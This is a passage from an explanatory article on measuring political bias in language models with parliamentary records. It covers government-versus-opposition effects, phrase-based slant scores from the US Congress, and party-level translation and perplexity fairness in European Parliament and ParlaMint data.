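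They then used the model's errors as data. If the model assigns a Social Democrat's speech to the conservative People's Party, the speech presumably resembles that party's. The two parties governed together in the late 1990s. The People's Party then governed with the right-wing Freedom Party, then with the Social Democrats again, and finally with the Freedom Party again.

Parties generally sounded more like their partners while they governed together, and less like the governing parties when in opposition. The Greens, for example, moved away from the Social Democrats when the Social Democrats governed and moved closer when both were in opposition. The changes weren't symmetrical. Most of the People's Party speeches that the model mistook for Social Democratic ones came before the People's Party's first coalition with the Freedom Party. When the People's Party and the Social Democrats governed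 together again, the People's Party never sounded as much like the Social Democrats as it had before, and mostly the Social Democrats sounded like the People's Party.

The evidence that parties move towards a particular partner is incomplete because the People's Party governed throughout the 22 years. The model had no examples of the party's speeches in opposition, so it may have learned to treat the language of government as People's Party language. It could then mistake a Social Democratic minister for a conservative simply because the minister defended the government. Of the 22 Social Democrats whom the model assigned to other parties, 19 went to the People's Party, and several of them were ministers.

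The model assigned two speeches by Claudia Schmied, a Social Democratic education minister, to different parties, although she was defending the government's policy of all-day childcare in both. It assigned the speech that defended the policy as free choice for parents to the People's Party, and the one that defended it as a way to reduce inequality to her own party. Its classifications must therefore have depended on something about the argument as well as on whether the speaker was in government.

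Members who changed parties generally began to sound like their new party after they had joined it, and the model couldn't predict who would switch. If speech mainly followed private conviction, some of the change should have come before they switched. However, many of them joined newly founded parties, which had no distinctive language yet for the model to detect.

### The same programme, before and after an election

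Suppose Berg's Workers' Party wins an election without changing its programme, which is to keep the Norvik ward open and drop the tax cut for large firms. In opposition, Berg asked, "Why does the minister refuse to keep the ward open? Drop the tax cut for large firms." Now, as health minister, she tells parliament, "We have found the money for the ward. We are dropping the tax cut for large firms."

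A program trained before the election gives negative points to phrases typical of the Workers' Party and positive points to phrases typical of the Enterprise Party.

| Phrase | Points | Berg in opposition | Berg as minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| "why" | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| "the minister" | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| "we have" | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| "we are" | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| "tax cut for large firms" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
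| Total | | −5 | +3 |

The program now places Berg with the right, although her policy goals have not changed. Only the last phrase is about her policy, and the other four outweigh it.

Party labels can mislead a test of a language model in the same way. If a model summarises announcements more accurately than attacks, it will do better on the governing party's speeches. Researchers may therefore report that the same model is biased towards the right if they test it before the election, and towards the left if they test it afterwards. Votes can mislead too, because entering government can change how often a party votes yes.

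### Who gets to speak, and about what

Even without a change of government, a party's speeches are a selected sample of its opinions. Çöltekin and colleagues note that a few people, including party leaders, give most of the speeches. If a leader speaks 400 times and a backbencher five times, the leader counts 80 times as much in the party's average. If the average includes at most 20 speeches per member, the leader counts four times as much. But a limit doesn't add the views of members who never speak, and leaders who control speaking time can keep critics within the party from speaking.

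Parliamentary rules affect the sample too. In Canada's question period, opposition members ask ministers mostly hostile questions, and government backbenchers only occasionally ask friendly ones. Hirst and colleagues contrast this with Australia and the United Kingdom, where the two sides share the questions more evenly. Identical parties could therefore have quite different records in Canada and the United Kingdom. Within Canada, the program scored 97 per cent on question period but only 83 per cent on ordinary debates.

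Politicians' jobs and backgrounds influence what they talk about. A finance minister has to discuss the budget, while an opposition member may be freer to choose a subject that embarrasses the government. In most of the 28 parliaments that Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues studied, women spoke relatively more about health, welfare and education, and men more about transport, the economy and defence. A party's mix of subjects may therefore partly reflect who holds its seats.

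How much it matters that some members speak more than others depends on what a researcher wants to measure. A researcher testing how accurately a model summarises a parliament's debates should use the speeches in the proportions in which members gave them. But to test how a model treats a party's views, the researcher has to keep a few prominent speakers from dominating the sample.

### Comparing like with like

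The most direct remedy is to compare the same party in and out of office. Suppose a model's summaries receive these average accuracy scores out of 100:

| | In opposition | In government |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' Party | 80 | 83 |
| Enterprise Party | 82 | 85 |

Before the election, the Enterprise Party governed and led by five points. In the full table, being in government adds three points for either party, and the Enterprise Party leads by two when both have the same role. Only those two points could reflect political bias.

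Many parties can't be compared this way because they stay in one role. Small and radical parties may spend decades in opposition, while Austria's People's Party was in government for the whole period of the study. The issues, the members and sometimes the programme also change between terms. Following the same individuals removes changes in membership, but it leaves much less text. When Hirst and colleagues used only Canadian members who had sat in both parliaments, accuracy in the English question period was 67 per cent, barely above the 64 per cent from always giving the more common answer. Among members who had sat in only one of the two, accuracy was 82 per cent, against a baseline of 52, so mixing the roles doesn't always remove the difference between parties.

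Researchers can also match speeches by topic. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues' data make this possible on a large scale because they combine topic labels with each party's government status. Speeches on crime are consistently the most negative in tone and speeches on culture the most positive, so without matching, a party that talks a lot about crime will sound harsher for that reason alone. But even after matching, a minister and a critic who are both talking about health play different roles. A broad label like "health" can also cover hospital funding in one party's speeches and abortion in another's. Stricter matching would discard the subjects that only one party raises, which may be the ones that best reveal its politics.

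The third option is to adjust for government status statistically. A simple version is:

score = a + b × position + c × government + error

Here, position is the party's place on the left–right scale, and government is 1 for parties in office and 0 for the others. In the example, the parties stand at 2.5 and 7.5 on the economic scale. The figures in the table give a = 79, b = 0.4 and c = 3, so moving five points to the right adds two points to the score, and being in government adds three.

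If the Workers' Party had always been in opposition and the Enterprise Party always in government, the researcher would have only the scores of 80 and 85. Either left-right position or government status could then explain the whole five-point difference, and the researcher could not use the formula to tell which. Data from more parties help if some right-wing parties are in opposition and some left-wing parties are in government.

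The formula also assumes that being in government affects every party equally, which is doubtful given the uneven changes in Austria. A single yes-or-no label treats a prime minister the same as a government backbencher, and it doesn't clearly fit a party that supports a minority government without joining it. Parties also sometimes change their policies to enter a coalition. The adjustment may then remove the change in policy along with the change in style, so researchers should also publish the unadjusted scores for government and opposition speeches.

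## Comparing model prose with the language of the US Congress

Researchers can also use politicians' speeches to measure the political lean of text that politicians didn't write. If a chatbot's answer about taxes uses many phrases that Republicans favour in Congress, it counts as closer to the Republicans. The researcher doesn't have to ask the chatbot for an opinion or have another model judge the answer. Economists developed this method for newspapers, and it works only if wording is a good guide to political lean.

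### Scoring newspapers by their phrases

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) looked for phrases that one party used much more than the other in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of Congress, and counted them in 433 US daily newspapers. Their main example is the federal tax on the assets of people who have died. That year, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The Washington Post printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", and the more conservative Washington Times printed it 1.3 times as often.

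Gentzkow and Shapiro selected 1,000 such phrases. For each one, they estimated how its use changes with a politician's ideology, which they measured by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the politician's constituency. A newspaper's score is then:

score = Σ b_p (f_p − a_p) / Σ b_p²

Here, f_p is phrase *p*'s share of all the selected phrases in the newspaper, and a_p and b_p are the intercept and slope of the line that relates a politician's use of the phrase to y, Bush's share of the vote in the politician's district. Suppose that, per thousand selected phrases, politicians say "death tax" 10y times and "estate tax" 10 − 10y times. A newspaper that prints them 4 and 6 times per thousand scores (10 × 4 + (−10) × (6 − 10)) / (10² + 10²) = 0.4, which means it uses the two phrases as often as a politician from a district where Bush won 40 per cent.

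Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that about 63 per cent of the variation in newspapers' scores is noise, because when they applied the formula to the politicians themselves, the results had a correlation of 0.61 with the real vote shares. The newspapers' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' ratings. Gentzkow and Shapiro also warn that the index compares newspapers with one another, not with a standard of unbiased reporting.

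### Rozado's procedure

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, applied the idea to language models:

1. Take the remarks in the Congressional Record from 2010 to 2022, remove very common words and procedural ones such as "chairman", and count every two-word phrase.
2. Calculate a chi-square statistic for each phrase, which is high when the parties' use of it differs strongly.
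3. Drop phrases that are rare outside Congress, meaning those not among the 200,000 most frequent in a sample of New York Times articles. Also drop the newspaper's 100 most frequent phrases, many of which are names such as "New York".
4. Keep the 1,000 phrases most typical of each party.
5. Have each model write 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 texts about each of 290 public figures.
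6. Count the 2,000 phrases in those texts and compare their frequencies with each party's.

The Democratic list includes "affordable care", "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican list includes "southern border", "tax increases" and "religious freedom".

For the chi-square, let R and D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats use a phrase, R′ and D′ the number of times they use all other phrases, and N the total of all four:

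χ² = N (R × D′ − D × R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

Suppose each party uses a million phrases, counting repeats, and Republicans use one particular phrase 900 times and Democrats use it 300 times. The bracket in the numerator is 900 × 999,700 − 300 × 999,100 = 600,000,000, and its square is 3.6 × 10¹⁷. The denominator is 1,200 × 1,000,000 × 1,000,000 × 1,998,800, or about 2.4 × 10²¹. Dividing gives 0.00015, and multiplying by N = 2,000,000 gives a chi-square of about 300.

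Rozado, like Gentzkow and Shapiro, prints the formula without N, which would give 0.00015. This doesn't affect which phrases they select, because N is the same for every two-word phrase. The statistic is also higher for phrases that are common enough to be informative. With 9 uses against 3, the ratio is still three to one, but the chi-square is only about 3. A phrase that one Republican used once and no Democrat used has a chi-square of 1, although its ratio is infinite.

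The last step uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of proportions are. It is 0 when they are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when they have nothing in common. If p and q are a phrase's shares in two texts and m is the average of p and q, then:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means that the model's phrases are closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'. In an example with only two phrases, "gun violence" and "tax increases", suppose Democrats use them in the proportions 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80 and a model 60 to 40. The model's divergence is then 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans, so its score is 0.035 − 0.125 = −0.09.

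### What Rozado found

| Models | Number | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational models, which people use as chatbots | 20 | Democrats, in every case |
| Base models, which have only learned to predict text | 6 | Democrats, but much less strongly |
| LeftwingGPT, further trained on left-wing text | 1 | Democrats, strongly |
| RightwingGPT, further trained on right-wing text | 1 | Republicans, but only slightly |

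All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The conversational ones include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early Grok, all since replaced by their makers. Newer studies have applied Congress's phrases to other text, including an AI-written encyclopaedia, but they don't repeat the comparison on the chatbots of 2026.

*IssueBench* (2025), which examines the positions in model-written text instead of its phrases, also reports a Democratic lean in every model it tested, on 20 issues. Results based on votes are less uniform. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models chose sides on bills from Congress, and the smaller version of Llama 3.1 sided more with Democrats while the larger one sided more with Republicans.

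### Where the neutral point lies

Rozado concedes that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. In the example above, if ordinary people also use "gun violence" and "tax increases" in the proportions 60 to 40, a model that writes exactly as they do would still score −0.09 and appear to lean towards the Democrats.

The result for RightwingGPT makes the everyday-English explanation more plausible. If a model deliberately trained to be right-wing barely lands on the Republican side, a neutral one might well land on the Democratic side. But Rozado points out that LeftwingGPT may just be more slanted than RightwingGPT. He also regards the everyday-English explanation as speculative, because nobody has a definitive sample of everyday English.

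The midpoint between the parties' speeches can be a poor dividing line for other kinds of text, such as television news. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) describes a phrase-based program that classified 71 per cent of Republican speeches in Congress and 42 per cent of Democratic ones as Republican. The corresponding figures for the conservative channel Fox News and the liberal channel MSNBC were 48 and 34 per cent. These figures correctly place Fox News to the right of MSNBC, but closer to Democratic speeches than to Republican ones. The program works differently from Rozado's, but anyone who used it to label text by the nearer party would conclude that Fox News leans left.

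Comparing a model's score with that of other text is safer than comparing it with zero. Base models can serve as a baseline because they learned to imitate ordinary web text. Conversational models score further towards the Democrats than base models do, which suggests that later training adds to whatever lean comes from everyday English. But base models often write incoherently and drift off the subject, so they may use fewer political phrases of any kind. Rozado accepts that this could make their lean look weaker than it is.

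Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, had a better baseline. They compared biographies of American politicians in Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, with Wikipedia's biographies of the same people. Their main tool was a text classifier, but they also counted phrases typical of each party in Congress between 1995 and 2017. Republican phrases were more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's. There was no such difference for Democrats. This comparison doesn't require a neutral point, but it can only show how Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, not which is fairer.

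### Topics, prompts and quotations

The Grokipedia result also means that a model's phrases can depend on whom it is writing about. For Rozado's totals, each model wrote 810 policy recommendations and 4,350 texts about public figures, so about 84 per cent of its texts were about people. A different selection of people could therefore have changed the score.

The choice of policy topics also affects the result. "Voting rights" was one of the topics in Rozado's prompts and is also on the Democratic list. A model that answers a question about voting rights will almost certainly repeat the phrase, even if it recommends stricter identity checks. Similarly, "affordable care" is part of the name of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed under President Obama, so even an opponent of the law may use the phrase when naming it.

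Gentzkow and Shapiro found an extreme case of this in the Chicago Defender, a historically Black newspaper. Its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it often printed "African American", a phrase typical of Democrats in Congress. They excluded it from their analysis. Rozado's Democratic list also includes "African Americans", which a model can hardly avoid when responding to a prompt about criminal justice reform or the history of voting rights.

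The wording of a prompt can also change a model's position. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models matched questions that differed only in politically contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed a model's stance in 16.9 per cent of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for closed ones. A prompt that uses one party's vocabulary may therefore change both the words in the answer and the view it expresses. Rozado's template, which asks how the US could "refine its policies concerning" a topic, is neutral, but the name of the topic may not be.

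Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, used phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record to score the slant of 6.9 million Reddit posts and comments. Comments that people had probably written with AI help tended to move towards the slant of the post they were answering. The researchers inferred AI use from the style of each comment, so they couldn't be sure about individual cases. If the pattern is real, a model's phrase score partly reflects the slant of the person it is replying to.

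A model can use a phrase without endorsing it, even when the prompt hasn't influenced its wording. For example, an accurate summary of Anna Berg's speech about the maternity ward has to mention a "tax cut for large firms", a phrase typical of the Workers' Party.

An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that partisan language and political positions are loosely connected. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text, then strengthened the pattern in one direction or the other while the model was writing. For the opening "Medicare for All would", the Democratic direction produced praise for the policy and the Republican one produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". But for "Repealing Obamacare would", both directions produced text opposing repeal, one quoting a Democratic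 senator and the other quoting medical associations. A researcher who wants to know a text's position therefore has to read the argument or have someone else classify it.

### Does a test that works on newspapers work on chatbots?

Rozado validated the method on a million articles published by 48 news outlets between 2017 and 2023. The phrase scores correlated at 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets from left to right. This is good evidence that the method can put outlets in roughly the right order, but a correlation can't show where the neutral point is.

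The result may not carry over to another kind of text. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, trained a program to predict politicians' ideology, as measured by their votes, from their phrases in Congress. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real values for politicians it hadn't seen, but only 0.225 with three trained raters' judgments of 250 television news segments. Another word-based method, which compared cable news with broadcast news and used no data from Congress, reached 0.82 on most of the same segments. Since counting words can work on television, the first program probably did poorly there because presenters and politicians express partisanship in different words.

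The problem is probably smaller for Rozado than the figure of 0.225 suggests, because that figure is for single segments of about 800 words. Rozado combined thousands of texts for each model, and much of the random noise cancels out in a sample that large. The noise remains when researchers score short texts separately. Half of the Reddit comments that Wang and colleagues analysed had 21 words or fewer, and at least half scored exactly zero. The comments' phrase scores were almost unrelated to their scores from seven other classifiers, none of which accounted for even 0.1 per cent of the variation.

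A larger sample doesn't remove errors that all lean in the same direction, and chatbot answers differ from news articles in ways that could produce such errors. A newspaper chooses its stories, so its attention to gun violence or the southern border may reveal a slant, whereas Rozado assigned the chatbots their topics. News outlets also range from clearly left to clearly right, while all 20 chatbots fell on the same side, so telling the chatbots apart requires a more precise measure. The obvious way to check for errors is to have people with different political views rate a sample of chatbot answers, as Dutta and colleagues' raters did with television, and compare those ratings with the phrase scores.

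Phrase lists also go out of date. "War in Iraq" was typical of Democrats in 2005, while Wang and colleagues' list for 2021 has "American rescue plan" for Democrats and "critical race theory" for Republicans. According to *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2022), the parties in Congress differed little in how they worded their speeches before the 1990s, so older records would help little. Rozado's list ends in 2022 and would need updating to test current models.

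### Phrase lists for more than two parties

In a parliament with eight parties, a researcher could calculate a model's divergence from each party and see which is closest. But the chi-square may leave out much of what the left has in common, because phrases that the greens and the socialists share don't distinguish either party from all the others. Small parties also produce less text, so their phrase frequencies are more erratic. This increases their divergence from any other text, so a model could appear far from a small party whatever it wrote.

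Gentzkow and Shapiro's version is easier to adapt because it relates phrases to a continuous scale. A researcher could replace the Bush vote with each party's CHES position, and estimate one set of slopes for economic left–right and another for GAL–TAN. A party such as Fidesz would then have a suitable position on both scales. Researchers would need a new phrase list for each language, and two-word phrases don't suit every language. German, for instance, has a single word for inheritance tax, *Erbschaftsteuer*.

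The government–opposition divide would be harder to remove. Even in Congress, some phrases on the 2005 lists mainly reflect which party was in charge. "Minority leader" was typical of Republicans because they had the majority and the phrase referred to their opponents. Rozado's record covers 13 years in which control of both chambers changed hands, so some of this effect should average out. In a parliament where one party has governed throughout, a phrase list could easily measure whether a model sounds like a minister. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) avoids phrase lists by having models vote on motions and using those votes to place the models on the CHES scales.

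## How well models predict and translate the speeches of different parties

Two papers by Lerner and Yvon examine whether models handle some parties' speeches worse than others, which phrase counts can't show because they measure only the text a model writes. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) compares how accurately models translate each party's speeches, and *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) compares how well models predict each party's words.

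### Translating the European Parliament

Official translators translate the European Parliament's debates into the EU's other languages, so researchers can compare a model's translation with a human one. Lerner and Yvon collected 72,234 sentences spoken between 2009 and 2011, each available in 21 languages and labelled with the speaker's party. They kept a sentence only if it matched exactly one sentence in every other language, which excluded about three quarters of the material.

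Five openly available models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families translated the 23,386 sentences from 2011 from each of 21 languages into the other 20, giving 420 language pairs. The translations received two automatic scores. sBLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with the official one. COMET is a program trained to estimate the quality rating a person would give.

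Scores from different language pairs can't simply be averaged, because the same number may be good for Finnish and poor for English. Lerner and Yvon therefore ranked the parliament's seven political groups and its non-attached members within each pair, and combined the rankings with a Borda count, a method borrowed from elections. The lowest-scoring group gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and the best of the eight gets 7. For *K* groups and *M* language pairs, a group's score is:

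Borda score = (1/*M*) Σ (*K* − the group's rank in each pair)

If the rankings were random, every group would average (*K* − 1)/2, or 3.5 for eight groups.

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, scored between 5.8 and 6.7 on COMET, depending on the model, and the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) scored between 5.2 and 5.8. The left-wing GUE-NGL scored between 0.3 and 0.9, and the non-attached members, many of them far right, between 0.8 and 2.4. The sBLEU rankings were more even, but GUE-NGL came last for every model. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the models favour the established parties of both left and right over outsiders.

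The Greens scored 3.4 to 3.8 on sBLEU, which is about equal treatment, but only 1.1 to 1.6 on COMET. Their results also varied by target language in a way that a general bias against green politics wouldn't produce. With the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, they had the best average sBLEU of all eight groups in translations into Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Latvian and Lithuanian, but were near the bottom in translations into English and Spanish.

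A Borda count also ignores the size of the differences. Llama 3.1 70B's translations into English had an average sBLEU of 39.8 for GUE-NGL and 41.6 for S&D. The gap between translating from Lithuanian (33.2) and from Spanish (48.7) was more than eight times as large. The 420 pairs also aren't independent tests, because they all use the same sentences. If GUE-NGL's sentences from 2011 happened to be hard to translate, the group would come last repeatedly for that reason alone. Its score near 0 is therefore good evidence of a consistent disadvantage, but not of a large one.

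Neither measure is designed to check whether a translation keeps the speaker's position. Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, question the common assumption that a translation close to the original in words and meaning also preserves its stance. If a model translated Anna Berg's "Keep the ward open" as "Keep the ward closed", it would get three of the four words right but reverse her position.

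### Perplexity and bits

Few parliaments publish official translations of their debates, so Lerner and Yvon looked for a measure that needs only the original text. They chose perplexity. A language model processes a text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The less probable the token that actually follows, the more bits it costs:

bits = Σ −log₂ P(token | all earlier tokens)

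perplexity = 2^(bits / number of tokens)

bits per character = bits / number of characters

Suppose a model gives the four words of "Keep the ward open" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. Encoding them takes 2 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 8 bits, or 2 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. A model that gave four words a probability of 1/4 each at every step would have the same perplexity. The sentence has 18 characters, including spaces, so it takes about 0.44 bits per character.

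Perplexity can't be compared between models that divide text into tokens differently. Bits per character avoids that problem but depends on spelling. For example, the German "putsch" has six letters and the Czech "puč" has three. For the European Parliament, where every sentence has an English version, Lerner and Yvon also divided the bits by the number of English characters. The three measures put the groups in much the same order.

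The ten models tested were the five that had done the translations and the base version of each. The other texts were ParlaMint speeches since 2022 and party manifestos since 2018, and the three datasets together covered 37 languages. In most languages, bits per character differed significantly between parties.

### Which parties the models predict well

The table shows the European Parliament results for the base version of Qwen3-4B, along with the COMET translation scores for its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

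| Group | Members at end of term | Perplexity | Extra bits per token, compared with EPP | Translation score (equal treatment = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 274 | 17.2 | 0 | 6.72 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 195 | 17.4 | 0.02 | 5.72 |
| EFD (Eurosceptic right) | 33 | 17.8 | 0.05 | 4.49 |
| ALDE (liberal) | 85 | 19.4 | 0.17 | 4.51 |
| GUE-NGL (left) | 35 | 19.6 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Greens | 58 | 20.4 | 0.25 | 1.63 |
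| ECR (conservative, Eurosceptic) | 56 | 20.7 | 0.27 | 3.20 |
| Non-attached | 30 | 21.3 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The base-2 logarithm of a perplexity gives the average number of bits per token. The non-attached members' text takes log₂ 21.3 = 4.41 bits per token and the EPP's takes log₂ 17.2 = 4.10. The difference of 0.31 bits is about 7.5 per cent of the EPP's figure, and it means that the model gives the non-attached members' tokens a probability about 19 per cent lower on average.

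All ten models predicted sentences from the EFD, the Eurosceptic group co-led by Nigel Farage, almost as well as those from the two largest groups, and better than those from the liberals. Hostility to the European Union therefore can't be the only reason the non-attached members are hard to predict.

The result is clearer for manifestos. Lerner and Yvon grouped the parties into five families and ranked the families by bits per character in each of ten languages. Equal treatment would give each family a Borda score of 2.0.

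| Party family | Range of scores across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Nationalist parties came last or nearly last in almost every language. Conservatives scored better than they would under equal treatment with every model, so the gap isn't between left and right. Parties to the left of the social democrats scored close to 2.0, which is weaker support for the claim that models predict the far left badly.

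Lerner and Yvon's party-by-party results for Portugal show how much the kind of text matters. The table gives the average bits per text for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The speeches are longer than the manifesto sentences, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Party | Speeches | Manifesto sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Socialists (PS) | 615 | 128 |
| Communists (PCP) | 622 | 134 |
| Social Democrats (PSD), centre-right despite the name | 643 | 137 |
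| People–Animals–Nature (PAN) | 649 | 127 |
| Left Bloc (BE), radical left | 656 | 136 |
| Liberal Initiative (IL) | 660 | 137 |
| CDS, conservative | 673 | 134 |
| Chega, far right | 675 | 152 |
| Livre, green left | 678 | 130 |

Lerner and Yvon describe the Left Bloc and Chega as the worst predicted parties and the Socialists as the best. This is right about Chega's manifesto, which models predict much worse than the others. However, models predict speeches by Livre and the CDS about as badly as Chega's, and speeches by the Communists almost as well as the Socialists', with the Left Bloc's in the middle. Livre's manifesto is among the easier ones to predict, so the party's politics can't be the only reason models predict its speeches poorly.

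### Does perplexity predict translation quality?

If low perplexity correlated with good translations, researchers could check a model's fairness in any language without official translations. Lerner and Yvon tested this by correlating each group's perplexity with its Borda score for translation. When the model was given the source sentence, the rank correlations ranged from −0.52 to −0.83 for sBLEU and from −0.64 to −0.95 for COMET. Without the source sentence, as would be the case where no official translations exist, they ranged from −0.26 to −0.74 for sBLEU and from −0.43 to −0.88 for COMET.

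All the correlations have the expected sign, but each is based on only eight groups. With eight, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and without the source sentence only the Qwen models reached it. Perplexity and translation quality are also related by construction, because sBLEU and COMET compare a translation with the official one, and perplexity is measured on that same official text. If the official translator chose an unusual phrase, perplexity rises and a good machine translation scores lower.

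A group's translation scores can be far from what you would expect from its perplexity. GUE-NGL ranks in the middle on perplexity but has the worst translation score in nine of the ten rankings. The EFD ranks third on perplexity, yet its sBLEU scores are slightly below equal treatment. Perplexity is useful for identifying parties that deserve a closer look, but it can't replace testing a model on the task itself, such as translation, summarising or forecasting votes.

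### Should every party be equally predictable?

Lerner and Yvon assume that a fair model gives all parties' texts the same perplexity. This matters because models generate answers from the same probabilities used to calculate perplexity, so a model that gives a party's words a low probability is less likely to produce them when it should, for example in a translation.

The trouble is that some texts are harder to predict for any reader. The average number of bits a model needs has two parts:

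average bits = unpredictability of the party's own language + shortfall of the model

A model's cross-entropy loss on a text is the entropy of the text plus the divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Only the divergence measures the model's error. Suppose a perfect model would need 4.1 bits per token for the Enterprise Party, whose members often say "I voted in favour of this report", and 4.4 for the Workers' Party, whose members tell stories about their constituents. That model would fail a fairness test requiring equal loss for both parties by 0.3 bits, and it could pass only by getting worse at predicting the Enterprise Party's speeches.

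The perplexities of base and instruction-tuned models had a correlation of 0.97 for Gemma and 0.99 for the others, so the groups were in nearly the same order before and after tuning. Lerner and Yvon take this as a sign that the unfairness comes from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. They may be right, but the order would be just as stable if some groups' sentences were inherently harder to predict. The gap between the EPP and the non-attached members grew slightly after tuning in all five pairs of models, by 0.01 to 0.15 bits per token.

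Researchers could train a small model on equal amounts of text from every party to investigate why some parties' speeches are harder to predict. Parties that remained harder to predict would probably have less predictable language, but if the gap disappeared, that would suggest that it came from the larger models' training data.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Large parties produce more text and are quoted more, so models have probably trained on more of their language. In the European Parliament, larger groups do tend to have lower perplexity. For Qwen3-4B, the rank correlation between size and perplexity is about −0.7, and it is −0.9 without the EFD. But the EFD, with 33 members, was easier to predict than ALDE, with 85, and Portugal's Communists are a small party with low perplexity. If size is the cause, small parties are still harmed, but not because of their ideology.

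Models have more context to draw on later in a text, so longer texts average fewer bits per character. Lerner and Yvon noticed this in the manifestos and the ParlaMint speeches and sampled them so that each party had a similar mix of short and long texts. They don't report doing so for the European Parliament, where some of the gap between groups may arise because some groups use shorter sentences.

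The translation study by Lerner and Yvon tested whether party still made a difference to translation scores once topic was included, using the European Parliament's committees as a rough proxy for topic. It did in at least 405 of the 420 language pairs on COMET, and in 255 to 331 on sBLEU. But the size of the gap between groups also varied with topic in at least 305 pairs, so a single figure for each group hides a good deal of variation.

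The original language of the speeches is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the groups draw their members from different countries. If many of a group's speeches were originally in Lithuanian, much of its text in the other 20 languages is translated from Lithuanian. Party again had a separate effect from original language in at least 405 language pairs on COMET, but in only 179 to 287 on sBLEU, which for one model was fewer than half the pairs. Excluding translations back into the language of the original speech didn't change the results.

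These checks are reasonable evidence that topic and language don't fully explain the differences between parties. They are less conclusive than the counts suggest, because even a tiny difference can be statistically significant across thousands of sentences, and sentences from the same speaker resemble each other. There are only about 30 non-attached members, so a few who speak often could determine the category's score. The checks also cover only translation, and the perplexity study has no equivalent.

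Unusual vocabulary is the explanation most closely tied to politics. A model needs many bits to encode a rare name like Norvik or a nickname that only one party uses for its opponents. This counts as unfair to the party if the model then translates the nickname as a politer word, which changes the party's message, but not if it translates the nickname correctly.

### Old speeches in the training data

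A model may do well on a speech because it was trained on that speech, a problem called leakage or contamination. This is a serious possibility here. The *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996–2011* (2012), a free collection made for training translation systems, added the debates from January to November 2011 in its May 2012 release. Those months cover nearly all of the period Lerner and Yvon used for testing.

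The researchers avoided two translation models known to have trained on parliamentary data, and checked how often the others reproduced the official translation exactly. Qwen3-8B did so for 0.2 per cent of sentences, which they take as a sign of very little contamination. The check would catch a model that repeats whole sentences from its training data, but not one that benefits from having seen them without repeating them word for word. The models also chose words with some randomness, so even a memorised sentence could come out slightly different.

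If a model's training data included the test speeches, its perplexity on them would be lower. The gaps between parties might not change if this affected all parties equally, but they would change if some speeches had been copied more often than others, as a party leader's might be on news sites and in press releases. A researcher could test for this by comparing the gaps in speeches given before the training data ended with the gaps in later speeches.

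### AI-written text in parliament

Newer speeches have the opposite problem: a language model may have written them. According to the summary of Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026), up to 15 per cent of parliamentary speeches in the UK and Sweden contain AI-written text. But the figure comes from *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026), which examined written statements in the UK and written motions in Sweden. The study excluded transcribed speeches because they contain traces of spontaneous talk.

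Suvanto and colleagues trained a program to distinguish AI-written text from human-written text. They used 1,400 texts from each parliament, all from before ChatGPT, and versions that chatbots wrote from summaries of those texts. The program adds up weights for words and pairs of words, and no single phrase decides the result. For instance, "United Kingdom" counts towards AI and "UK" towards a human author.

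| | UK, 2021 | UK, January–April 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one paragraph flagged | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| Flagged when classified as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |

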